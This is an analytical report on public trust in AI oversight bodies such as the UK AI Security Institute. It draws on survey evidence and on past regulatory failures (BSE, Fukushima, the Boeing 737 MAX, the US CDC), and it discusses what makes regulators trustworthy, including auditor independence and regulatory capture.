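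Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compiles surveys by other organisations. AI News (2026) reports from it that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest figure quoted was Singapore's 81%.

| Survey result | What Americans were asked about | Share with trust or confidence |
|---|---|---|
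| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Trust in the US to regulate AI effectively | 44% |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 report | Trust in the government to regulate AI responsibly | 31% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | At most 33% |

The questions and answer scales in the table differ, so the figures don't establish that trust fell and then recovered slightly. For example, someone may expect a government to regulate effectively but not responsibly.

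Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports median trust of 53% for the EU, 37% for the US and 27% for China. People with a generally favourable view of a power tended to trust it more on AI. They had little other basis for judging the EU, because the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025, after the interviews.

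Flanders and Nungsari cite the 2025 edition of another large international survey, run by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, as evidence that trust in AI and acceptance of it can be higher in emerging economies than in rich ones. This finding is about trust in the technology, so it would be wrong to quote it as trust in regulators.

High trust isn't necessarily warranted. Norris found that in countries without a free press, people's trust in government did not rise with its quality.

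### An experiment on the design of regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between proposals for regulating AI, whereas most polls let people ask for everything at once. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare invented options whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, which dealt with AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen innovation or people's safety, whether government authorities or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

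Purpose mattered most. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time against 44%. This understates the preference slightly, because in three pairs out of seven both proposals had the same purpose, and each then had an even chance on average. If *p* is the share of people who chose safety when the two proposals differed in purpose, then

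$$0.56 = \tfrac{3}{7}\times 0.5 + \tfrac{4}{7}\,p,$$

which makes *p* about 0.6.

The gap between government authorities and technology firms was only about three points. By the same calculation, people chose the government's proposal over a firm's about 53% of the time. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred government. Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

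The small gap is surprising, given that 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It partly reflects averaging across countries. People may also have cared more about a rule's purpose than about who wrote it, or distrusted the government nearly as much as the firms. Or they may have assumed that someone else would enforce the rule, since the proposals didn't say who would.

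The preference for international regulation was just as small on average. American respondents did not share it, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation.

The experiment didn't include independent bodies among the options, so it can't confirm that people would choose one over a government department. It also didn't vary who funds a regulator, whether the regulator can stop a model's release, or whether it publishes its results. An experiment that varied these features would be more useful to anyone designing an oversight body.

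### Opinions of AISI and its counterparts

No published survey seems to include a question that names CAISSI or the EU AI Office. The one survey about AISI, by Diffusion, measured whether people viewed AISI favourably or unfavourably, which is not quite the same as whether they trusted it.

In the survey, 54% of respondents had no opinion of AISI, the highest share for any institution. Its net score, the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one, was −8. If the other 46% all took a side, about 19% had a favourable view and 27% an unfavourable one. "Independent regulators" scored +26, while AI companies scored −24.

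*UK Compass* concludes that the public wants AISI to become an independent watchdog with legal powers. That may be true, but the scores are weak evidence for it. "Independent regulators" is a broad category and the word "independent" is appealing, while few people recognise the name "AI Security Institute". A better test would be to describe AISI to all respondents, tell a random half that it had legal powers, and compare the two groups' answers.

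It is also unclear what the 27% had against AISI. The survey took place eight months before AISI's testing accident became public. Some of them may have been expressing their opinion of AI or the government, as happened with GM food.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which AISI is part of, surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. Its key findings, in DSIT (2026), show that 97% were at least aware of AI. They cover how people use AI and what worries them about it, but not what they think of AISI.

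Australia has the best data on awareness. Talbot Mills Research polled 2,010 adults there on 20–28 January 2026 for a group that campaigns for AI safety. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that only 9% had heard about the government's recent announcements on its AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. The pollsters then told respondents that the institute was meant to keep people safe by building expertise, coordinating the government's response and supporting regulators. Given that description, 57% expected it to be effective, though only 12% said "very effective", and 24% expected it to be ineffective.

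About 81% of people offered a judgement, and at most 9% had known about the institute beforehand. At least seven in ten people were therefore judging a body they had not knowingly heard of, based on a flattering sentence about its aims. The 57% shows that Australians like the idea of such an institute, but it can't reflect how well the institute works.

Survey summaries can easily confuse support for government powers with support for a particular institute. A web summary of Diffusion's survey, *UK AI Compass*, says that 78% want "the AI Security Institute, or similar" to have real powers. But the full report describes a choice between trusting companies to manage safety voluntarily and giving the government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems. Most people have no opinion of the institute itself.

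### Do people who trust institutions think better of AI?

The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers measure different kinds of trust. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies. On average, each study used the word "trust" more than 100 times, although only about a tenth focused on trust. The word could refer to trust in an AI system's reliability, in its developers or in public institutions.

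When polls ask specifically about trust in institutions to manage AI, that trust looks strongly linked to attitudes towards the technology. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, and Ipsos polled 3,727 UK adults in 2025. Helen Margetts, a guest author of the resulting report, says in the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* that enthusiasm for AI is strongly related to trust in public institutions to manage and regulate it. Similarly, Ipsos (2026) describes the US as an outlier among countries, with little trust in government to regulate AI responsibly and a lot of nervousness about AI.

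The link with trust in institutions generally is less consistent. Flanders and Nungsari used provisional data from the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of those who took a side, 57% said good. They trained a model to predict this answer from people's other answers, and the best predictor was the belief that science and technology make the world better.

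In two of the three groups into which the researchers sorted the countries, people who saw their institutions as competent and honest tended to think better of AI, after allowing for their other values. But in the model for all countries together, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots could be associated with a worse opinion of AI.

Flanders and Nungsari suggest that some people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to control it, while others may welcome it because they distrust institutions and hope machines will do better. Someone who has to bribe officials to get a permit, for instance, might prefer to deal with software. If both kinds of people are common, the two effects partly cancel out in an average. The survey can't show whether they do, because it had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace anyone.

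These are again correlations between answers given at one time, so they don't show that raising trust in an oversight body would change people's minds about AI.

### What a survey of warranted trust would ask

Suppose 40% of British adults said in a poll that they trusted AISI. Nobody could tell whether that was too many or too few without examining AISI's work. Even if AISI deserved everyone's trust, the 40% might trust it because its name sounds official, in which case their trust would not be warranted.

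A more useful survey would start by asking whether people had heard of AISI. It could also ask about an invented institute, to estimate how many people claim to know bodies that don't exist. It would then ask how far people trust AISI to do particular tasks, such as measuring a model's hacking ability or publishing a result that embarrasses a developer. It would also test whether people know a few basic facts, such as that AISI can't ban a dangerous model.

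The survey should also find out whether people's trust responds to evidence. Asking them directly isn't reliable, since few people would admit to being swayed by a crest. An experiment would work better. The researchers could describe an invented testing institute to everyone, then tell a random half that outside scientists had repeated its tests and got the same results, and tell the other half that the scientists had found serious errors. Here is how two different publics might respond:

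| | Trust after good news | Trust after bad news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public A | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Public B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An ordinary poll would find the same level of trust in both publics, but only Public A pays attention to the quality of the work. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of more than about four or five points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers could also randomly add a government crest to the description. It would be a bad sign if the crest raised trust as much as the scientists' findings did.

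The experiment would show how people respond to evidence they are shown, but people are seldom shown such evidence in ordinary life. Researchers could therefore also interview the same people about a real institute every few months. If they had measured trust in AISI in July 2026 and again in September, they might have learned how many people heard about its accident and whether those who did changed their minds.

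## What happens when trust and trustworthiness come apart?

People can go on trusting a regulator long after it stops deserving their trust, and they often find out only through a disaster. AI oversight bodies are too new for this to have happened to them, but it has happened to older regulators. People put too much trust in the authorities responsible for beef in Britain, nuclear plants in Japan and aircraft in the United States. The case of US vaccine authorities is different because trust in them since 2020 has varied with party politics as well as with their conduct.

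### Mad cow disease and the Food Standards Agency

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. It became an epidemic in Britain in the late 1980s because farmers had long fed cattle meal made partly from the remains of other animals. For about ten years the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of television cameras. Sales dipped after each scare, but most people kept eating beef.

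The ministry was better than its later reputation. After two and a half years, the BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, concluded that most of those who dealt with BSE before March 1996 came out of it with credit (a minister read the key conclusions to Parliament: Hansard 2000). The Caterer's *Conservatives misjudged risks of BSE* adds that the inquiry cleared the government of lying and of putting farmers' interests before consumers'. Enforcement was weaker, and the inquiry criticised it. The Labour minister Nick Brown, attacking his opponents' record in a debate, said that a political taste for a "culture of deregulation" had made the failures worse (Hansard 2001).

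The officials' worst fault was in what they told the public. According to The Independent's account of the inquiry, they covered up the disease for the first six months and hid nothing after that. But their early confidence rested on a theory that BSE would behave like scrapie, a sheep disease that doesn't harm humans. They published the growing evidence against this theory without telling the public that a risk to humans now looked more likely. They also often called beef safe without explaining that this depended on slaughterhouses removing the parts most likely to carry infection. So shoppers who trusted the ministry believed that beef was safe, while the ministry's own view was closer to "probably safe, if everyone follows the rules".

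On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans, as a new form of the fatal brain condition Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. Nearly 180 people in the country have since died of it. The BSE Inquiry found that the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in government statements about risk. Officials had played down the danger because they thought it remote and feared an "alarmist over-reaction". Their reassurance probably damaged trust more in the end than an honest statement of doubt would have.

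In April 2000, six months before the inquiry reported, the government moved responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency (FSA). Unlike the ministry, the agency doesn't have to promote farming. It can publish the advice it gives to ministers, and its board meets in public.

Surveys soon found a fair amount of trust in the Food Standards Agency. A health minister told Parliament that 71% of consumers had heard of the agency and about 80% of those trusted it, or roughly 57% of all consumers (Hansard, 2002). FeedNavigator's *Is food safety less of a worry now?* (2003) reported that 60% were confident in the agency's role in 2002, ten points more than in an earlier survey. The Food Standards Agency (2010) put the figure at 63% in March 2010, so confidence rose quickly and then levelled off. Because the agency's surveys only began in 2000, they can't show whether it won back all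 the trust the ministry had lost.

It is also unclear how much of the rise the agency earned. BSE was dying out anyway. Cases in cattle fell from over 37,000 in 1992 to little more than 1,000 in 2002, and the share of people worried about it fell from 61% to 45% in two years. Worry about GM food also fell, from 43% to 36%, which the decline of BSE can't directly explain. People may have felt better about food regulation in general, or newspapers may have written less about food risks.

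Most people still know little about the Food Standards Agency. In one of its more recent surveys, 8% of respondents knew a lot about it, 50% knew a little, and 32% had heard of it but knew nothing about it. Few of them can have trusted it because they had read its published advice. Journalists and consumer groups can read it for them, but outsiders don't catch everything, and neither does the agency. In 2013 Ireland's food safety authority, rather than the agency, discovered horsemeat in beefburgers on sale in British supermarkets.

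### Japan's nuclear regulator before and after Fukushima

Before 2011, officials and power companies in Japan assured the public that a severe nuclear accident could not happen there. Japanese critics later called this belief the "safety myth". The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power.

Japan's parliament set up its own inquiry after the Fukushima accident. The inquiry's ten members, who included a seismologist, a chemist and a science journalist, held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to "regulatory capture", as Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports.

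The capture worked mainly through delay. From 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami high enough to reach the plant could cut off all its electricity, which the operators needed to cool the reactors. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but did not order it to act. The industry resisted new safety rules partly because they would suggest that existing plants were not safe enough, which could help people suing to close them. NISA had told the public that the plants were safe, so it had the same reason to avoid new rules. According to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012), the inquiry found that the regulators and TEPCO "deliberately postponed decisions" or took the ones that suited them.

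On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO said that nobody could have foreseen it. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* rejected this, calling the accident "manmade" and blaming collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It traced the collusion to how the system was organised rather than to the incompetence of individuals. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reads the inquiry as blaming Japanese culture. That diagnosis is much less useful, because a government can move a regulator out of a ministry but can do little to change a culture.

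Japan moved nuclear regulation out of the economy ministry in September 2012, when the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA. A rule was meant to stop the new authority's staff from going back to departments that promote nuclear power. The authority can apply new safety standards to old plants, and every reactor had to pass a fresh review before restarting. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor restart because of a possible active fault underneath. This was its first refusal under the new standards, and a decision NISA seems unlikely to have made.

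It is hard to tell whether the Japanese public noticed any improvement in the nuclear regulator, because pollsters usually ask whether reactors should restart, not whether people trust the regulator. There is more evidence on how Japan manages risk in general. A follow-up inquiry, *10 year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), compared the government's handling of Fukushima with its handling of COVID-19 and found the same basic problems of governance and leadership under two different ruling parties. So Japan seems to have improved its nuclear regulator without getting much better at managing crises.

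### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe to fly. Passengers relied on this, and so did aviation authorities in other countries. Those authorities accepted FAA certificates with limited checks of their own, because the FAA had a long and very good record and repeating its work would have been expensive. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) notes that the MAX was the twelfth version of the 737. The plane therefore needed only an amended certificate, and the review concentrated on what had changed.

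One of the changes was software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's input. It relied on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

The FAA did not examine all of this itself. American law lets it delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, who act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays their salaries. This helps because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could never hire enough people to replace them, but it only works if the FAA learns what it needs to know. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, congressional investigators concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots "in several critical instances". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX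 probe* (2020) summarises the five main causes of the disaster that they listed. One was "conflicted representation", meaning that the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA also had reasons to please Boeing.

In October 2018 a MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond if the software misfired, but kept the aircraft flying. In December its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. In March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, Europe did so the day after that, and the FAA was the last major authority to follow.

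The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) describes "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan. But the main criticism doesn't depend on the Democrats, because the Transportation Department's inspector general, who answers to neither party, reported in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

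Congress kept delegation but tightened it with a law in December 2020. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, companies face penalties for pressuring those employees, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of signing off each new MAX before delivery.

The clearest sign that trust in the FAA had fallen is how other authorities behaved. Europe's regulator ran its own review and test flights, approved the MAX two months after the FAA did, and said it would do more of its own checking of American designs in future. Chinese airlines did not fly the MAX again until January 2023.

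They were probably right to be careful. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in mid-air because Boeing workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The head of the FAA then told the Senate that the agency had been "too hands-off" in supervising production. The reforms after the crashes had dealt mainly with how the FAA approves a design, but this failure was in how Boeing built the aircraft.

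### Vaccine authorities in the United States

In March 2020, about 85% of both Democrats and Republicans trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. The CDC recommends vaccines for Americans on the advice of a panel of outside experts.

Some of the trust the CDC lost next had to do with its performance. Early in the pandemic it sent out faulty COVID-19 tests and reversed its advice on masks, and in 2022 its director admitted to serious public mistakes. *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* found that the share of adults with high confidence in the CDC fell from 82% in February 2020 to 56% in 2022. But performance doesn't easily explain the gap that opened between Democrats and Republicans, who were judging the same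 agency. By September 2023, TechTarget reports, 88% of Democrats but only 40% of Republicans trusted the CDC for vaccine information.

Part of that gap may come from values. Someone who thought that school closures did more harm than the infections they prevented had a reason to trust a cautious agency less, even if its science was sound. Politicians can also create distrust. *Rebuilding GeoHealth*, a paper on environmental health research, cites studies that attribute falling trust in science more to partisan signals and the media than to the research findings. According to *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust*, when an agency revises its advice because the evidence has changed, its opponents can present the revision as incompetence or bad faith.

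People disagree about how trustworthy the authorities have been since 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary that February. In June he removed all 17 members of the expert panel and appointed his own. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases in its routine childhood programme to 11, down from 17 a few months earlier.

Kennedy accused the old panel of being too close to drug companies and predicted that the shorter schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". He was right that trust was already low among Republicans, and 42% of adults support a shorter schedule. Medical groups, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, sued him. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that he had broken a law requiring balanced panels and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. The judge blocked 13 appointees and the shorter schedule.

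The government has appealed only against the block on the appointees. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports the government's argument that the ruling has left the panel unable to meet. Some of the appeal judges also doubted whether the lower court had justified the block, so the legal question was still open at the October hearing.

In August 2026 President Trump ordered health officials to split the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine into three. Doctors and some Republican lawmakers objected that the science doesn't support this and that it could put children at risk, according to *Trump's vaccine executive order draws bipartisan criticism, pushback from doctors* (Gray, 2026). The critics have much the better scientific case, because nobody has shown that separate injections are safer, and children would wait longer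 for full protection.

Two series of polls have measured trust in the CDC over this period, one by the health research organisation KFF and the other by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation.

| Trust in the CDC | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, vaccine information, September 2023 | 88% | 61% | 40% | 63% |
| KFF, vaccine information, January 2026 | 55% | 46% | 43% | 47% |
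| Harvard, health recommendations, spring 2025 | 92% | 77% | 63% | 77% |
| Harvard, health recommendations, spring 2026 | 34% | 47% | 67% | 50% |

Both series show a large drop in Democrats' trust, but their other results mostly differ. In *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, Republicans are almost twice as trusting as Democrats by the end. In KFF's poll (2026), Democrats are still more trusting. The polls asked different questions, which matters because someone might trust the CDC's advice on diet but not on vaccines. The second Harvard poll also took place about two months after KFF's.

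The polls also disagree about when Democrats lost trust, which matters for whether they were reacting to the agency or to the president. KFF found Democrats' trust already down to about 70% in April 2025, before Kennedy replaced the panel, which looks like a reaction to who was in charge. But in Harvard's March 2025 poll, with Kennedy already in office, 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC, so their trust must have collapsed over the following year, as the policies changed. Democrats probably reacted to both the leadership and the policies. Republicans' trust fell from 51% in April 2025 to 43% in January 2026 in KFF's polls, but each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the fall could be chance.

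In the Harvard polls, Democrats' trust in the CDC fell after spring 2025 while Republicans' trust held steady, so the two parties can't both have been tracking the same quality of work. If the CDC became less trustworthy over that period, Republicans failed to notice. If it became more trustworthy, Democrats were badly wrong. Both could be right only if they wanted different things from the agency.

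Kennedy's prediction has not come true so far. KFF found that among the half of adults who had heard about the shorter schedule, 53% trusted federal health agencies less because of it and 14% trusted them more. Even among supporters of Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement, about as many trusted the agencies less (27%) as trusted them more (28%).

Trust in vaccines fell much less than trust in the CDC. Harvard found that the share of people calling childhood vaccines "very safe" fell by six points in the year when trust in the CDC fell by 27. In KFF's January poll, at least eight in ten supporters of each party were confident that the MMR vaccine is safe. Many people seem to have found other advisers. About local health agencies, the public remained largely positive, with 70% still trusting them. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* (2026)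 describes a poll in which 35% had more confidence in the pediatricians' guidelines than in the CDC's, while 8% preferred the CDC's. States are increasingly setting their own vaccine policy, according to KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026).

### Who could have seen it coming

There were warnings before each of the three disasters, but the most specific ones reached very few people.

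| | Warning | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| BSE | Civil servants raised a possible danger to humans in February 1988 | Ministers |
| BSE | A pet cat died of a similar disease in 1990 | Everyone |
| Fukushima | TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres | TEPCO, and NISA four days before the accident |
| Fukushima | TEPCO admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records | Everyone |
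| 737 MAX | 39% of Boeing staff who did FAA work and answered a 2016 survey reported undue pressure | Boeing |
| 737 MAX | The inspector general criticised the FAA's oversight of delegated work in 2015 | Everyone |

A member of the public could have learned that BSE was jumping between species, that a nuclear company had lied to its regulator, or that the FAA was not closely supervising the people it delegated to. These facts would not have shown that beef could kill people or that a particular aircraft had a dangerous fault, but they would have been a good reason to ask more questions.

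Public warnings are easy to ignore when nothing has gone wrong yet. The seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi had warned since 1997 that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster in Japan, and in 2006 he resigned from a government panel because he thought its new earthquake guidelines were too weak. He later served on the parliamentary inquiry. In October 2018, three years after the inspector general's criticism and less than a month before the first MAX crash, Congress passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more.

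In polls, trust in the CDC split by party and then shifted after an election, which was a warning sign. Pew's figures on AI regulation show a similar pattern.

### Did redesign bring trust back?

The FSA is the clearest success, though the evidence is modest. About six in ten people had confidence in it within three years, and its openness gives informed outsiders better grounds for trust than the old ministry gave them. The public probably doesn't rely on those grounds, since few people know much about the agency. Japan's new nuclear regulator has behaved more independently than NISA and so deserves more trust, but it isn't clear that the public trusts it more.

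Aviation authorities now trust one another less, but their trust may be the best founded of all. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Europe's regulator largely relied on the FAA's judgment. Afterwards, it ran its own tests and based its approval of the aircraft on its own evidence. A survey that measured only levels of trust would have recorded this change as a loss.

The reorganisation of the US vaccine panel was meant to restore trust, but trust has fallen since. One difference is that after BSE and Fukushima, nearly everyone agreed that the old regulator had failed, and roughly why. Americans disagree about whether the old panel or the new one is the problem, so a change that reassures one side alarms the other. A government that redesigned an AI oversight body during a similar dispute might see the same result.

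### What failures can't show

It is tempting to conclude that regulators fail when they are too close to the industry they regulate. This seems to fit NISA and the FAA, and to a lesser extent the agriculture ministry, which had to promote farming even though Lord Phillips did not find that it favoured farmers. But disasters are a biased sample. Suppose that 60% of all regulators have close ties of this kind. If the ties made no difference at all, three failures picked at random would still all have them more than a fifth of the time:

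$$0.6^3 \approx 0.22.$$

To find out whether close ties matter, one would also need to know how common they are among regulators that did well.

Whether a regulator's failures come to light depends on luck. NISA regulated both Fukushima and the Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake. Onagawa survived, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground decades earlier. Its survival counts against blaming Japanese culture for the Fukushima disaster. It also shows that the outcome at one plant reveals little about the regulator. If the tsunami had struck only Onagawa, people might have taken the plant's survival as proof that NISA was doing its job.

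Governments also rarely hold inquiries into bodies that deserved more trust than they got. In 1998 a paper, later retracted by the journal, wrongly suggested that the MMR vaccine caused autism. British health authorities correctly insisted that the vaccine was safe, but uptake among young children in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Some parents may have remembered the government wrongly assuring them that beef was safe during the BSE crisis.

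A fairer test would be to choose a large group of regulators today, record how each is organised and how much people trust it, and follow all of them for twenty years, including the ones that never make the news.

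## What makes an oversight body deserve trust?

An oversight body is more likely to deserve trust if it has skilled staff, access to the models it needs to test, and findings that neither developers nor ministers can shape. It also helps if the body must publish what it finds, face outside checks, correct its mistakes and listen to the public about priorities. Each feature prevents a particular kind of failure, but most have drawbacks, sometimes because they weaken another feature.

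The best evidence on several features at once comes from competition authorities, the agencies that stop companies from fixing prices or abusing a monopoly. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) compares the authorities of 30 mostly rich countries between 2005 and 2014. Unlike studies of disasters, it covers good regulators as well as bad ones. A trade publication gives each authority up to five stars a year, based on its editors' judgement and a survey of lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities.

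An authority that was average in every respect had a 20% chance of getting four stars or more. Raising its legal independence from politicians to the top fifth increased that chance to just over 40%. Greater legal powers had a similar effect.

These are correlations, and the stars reflect professionals' opinions, not the public's. Competition authorities also deal with the whole economy, so no single industry can easily dominate them. An AI oversight body deals with a handful of companies, so independence from industry is more important for it than for the authorities in this study.

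### Technical competence

An honest body can declare a dangerous model safe if it lacks the skill to test it properly. In the competition study, authorities with more staff had better ratings, though adding 100 people made less difference than greater independence or powers. Years of experience made no measurable difference. The effect of staff numbers disappeared when the researchers measured them relative to the size of the economy, which suggests that an authority mainly needs enough people to specialise. If the same is true in AI, a small country needs about as many testers as a large one, because it faces the same models.

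Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that specialised non-profits and state institutes probably employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the most advanced models. Outside testers usually get a few days to a few weeks with a model. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

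Competence is expensive for an oversight body. It can also weaken the body's independence, because many of the people who know AI models best have worked for the developers or own shares in them.

### Independence from developers

People who test a developer's models have a reason to be lenient if the developer can choose them, pay them or later hire them. An experiment on pollution provides the strongest evidence that this incentive matters and that better rules can help.

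In the Indian state of Gujarat, private auditors measure pollution from industrial plants and report it to the state regulator. Normally the plants choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. They took 473 plants and, in a randomly chosen half, changed four things:

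- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a fifth of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 80%, and the plants polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the problem wasn't just a few dishonest people.

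Gujarat already had sensible rules on paper. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for filing inaccurate reports. But an audit often cost less than proper readings would have, so some auditors presumably didn't take them. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. It would also be harder to copy in AI, where good testers may reasonably disagree about how dangerous a model is.

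The prospect of a future job can also influence people's decisions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, by Tabakovic and Wollmann, examines American patent examiners, many of whom leave to work for law firms that file patents. Their summary for the Cato Institute reports that these examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. Other inventors cited those patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality. The bias was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. Analysts at credit rating agencies also gave slightly inflated ratings to companies they later joined, according to Chicago Booth.

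Staff's past jobs can also bias their oversight. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee studied staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator, who had come from large accounting firms. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that these staff were less likely to spot errors in accounts their old firm had audited, even though they had nothing to gain. This bias faded over several years. Many regulators have a "cooling-off" period during which staff can't work on or for certain companies, but it typically lasts only one or two years.

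A longer cooling-off period would reduce bias but deter good applicants, and Tabakovic and Wollmann don't think their results justify one for patent examiners without more evidence. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor would not be allowed to own shares in the company, but people who had recently worked there could do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction. This keeps most of their expertise while leaving the final judgement to others.

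### Has industry captured AI policy?

Wei, Ezell and colleagues say in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that regulatory capture has occurred only if a policy goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. On this definition, successful lobbying for a good rule isn't capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials came up with on their own.

In early 2024, researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, meaning steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, for instance by presenting regulation as a threat to America in its race with China. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in 10.

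Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules than about the kind of capture described by the traditional theory, in which large companies use strict rules to keep out competitors. But they could say little about capture of the enforcers, because the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI.

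In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. They found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of capture in 100 news articles from around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. One of the most common was the argument that regulation stifles innovation, which fits what Wei and colleagues heard about agenda-setting. But a company can make that argument without persuading anyone, and sometimes the argument is correct, so the cases are better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed.

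Another theory is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of it using 2,664 public comments sent to US agencies about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. So companies don't seem to be overwhelming regulators through public comments. They may still influence regulators in private meetings, which this study could not observe.

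There are good reasons to expect capture to be a lasting risk in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to fast innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the risk of capture to argue against a central government regulator. It also observes that AI threatens the interests of lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry, among others, so a regulator could resist pressure from AI companies and still serve one of these groups instead of the public.

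### Independence from ministers

A minister may want good news before an election, or may not want to upset a company about to build a data centre. Fixed terms, protection from dismissal and a law against overruling the body's decisions make it harder for the minister to act on these wishes. Independence may also improve the work because agencies may be freer to hire outside experts and their leaders can plan beyond the next election. The competition study can't show which of these explains the better ratings.

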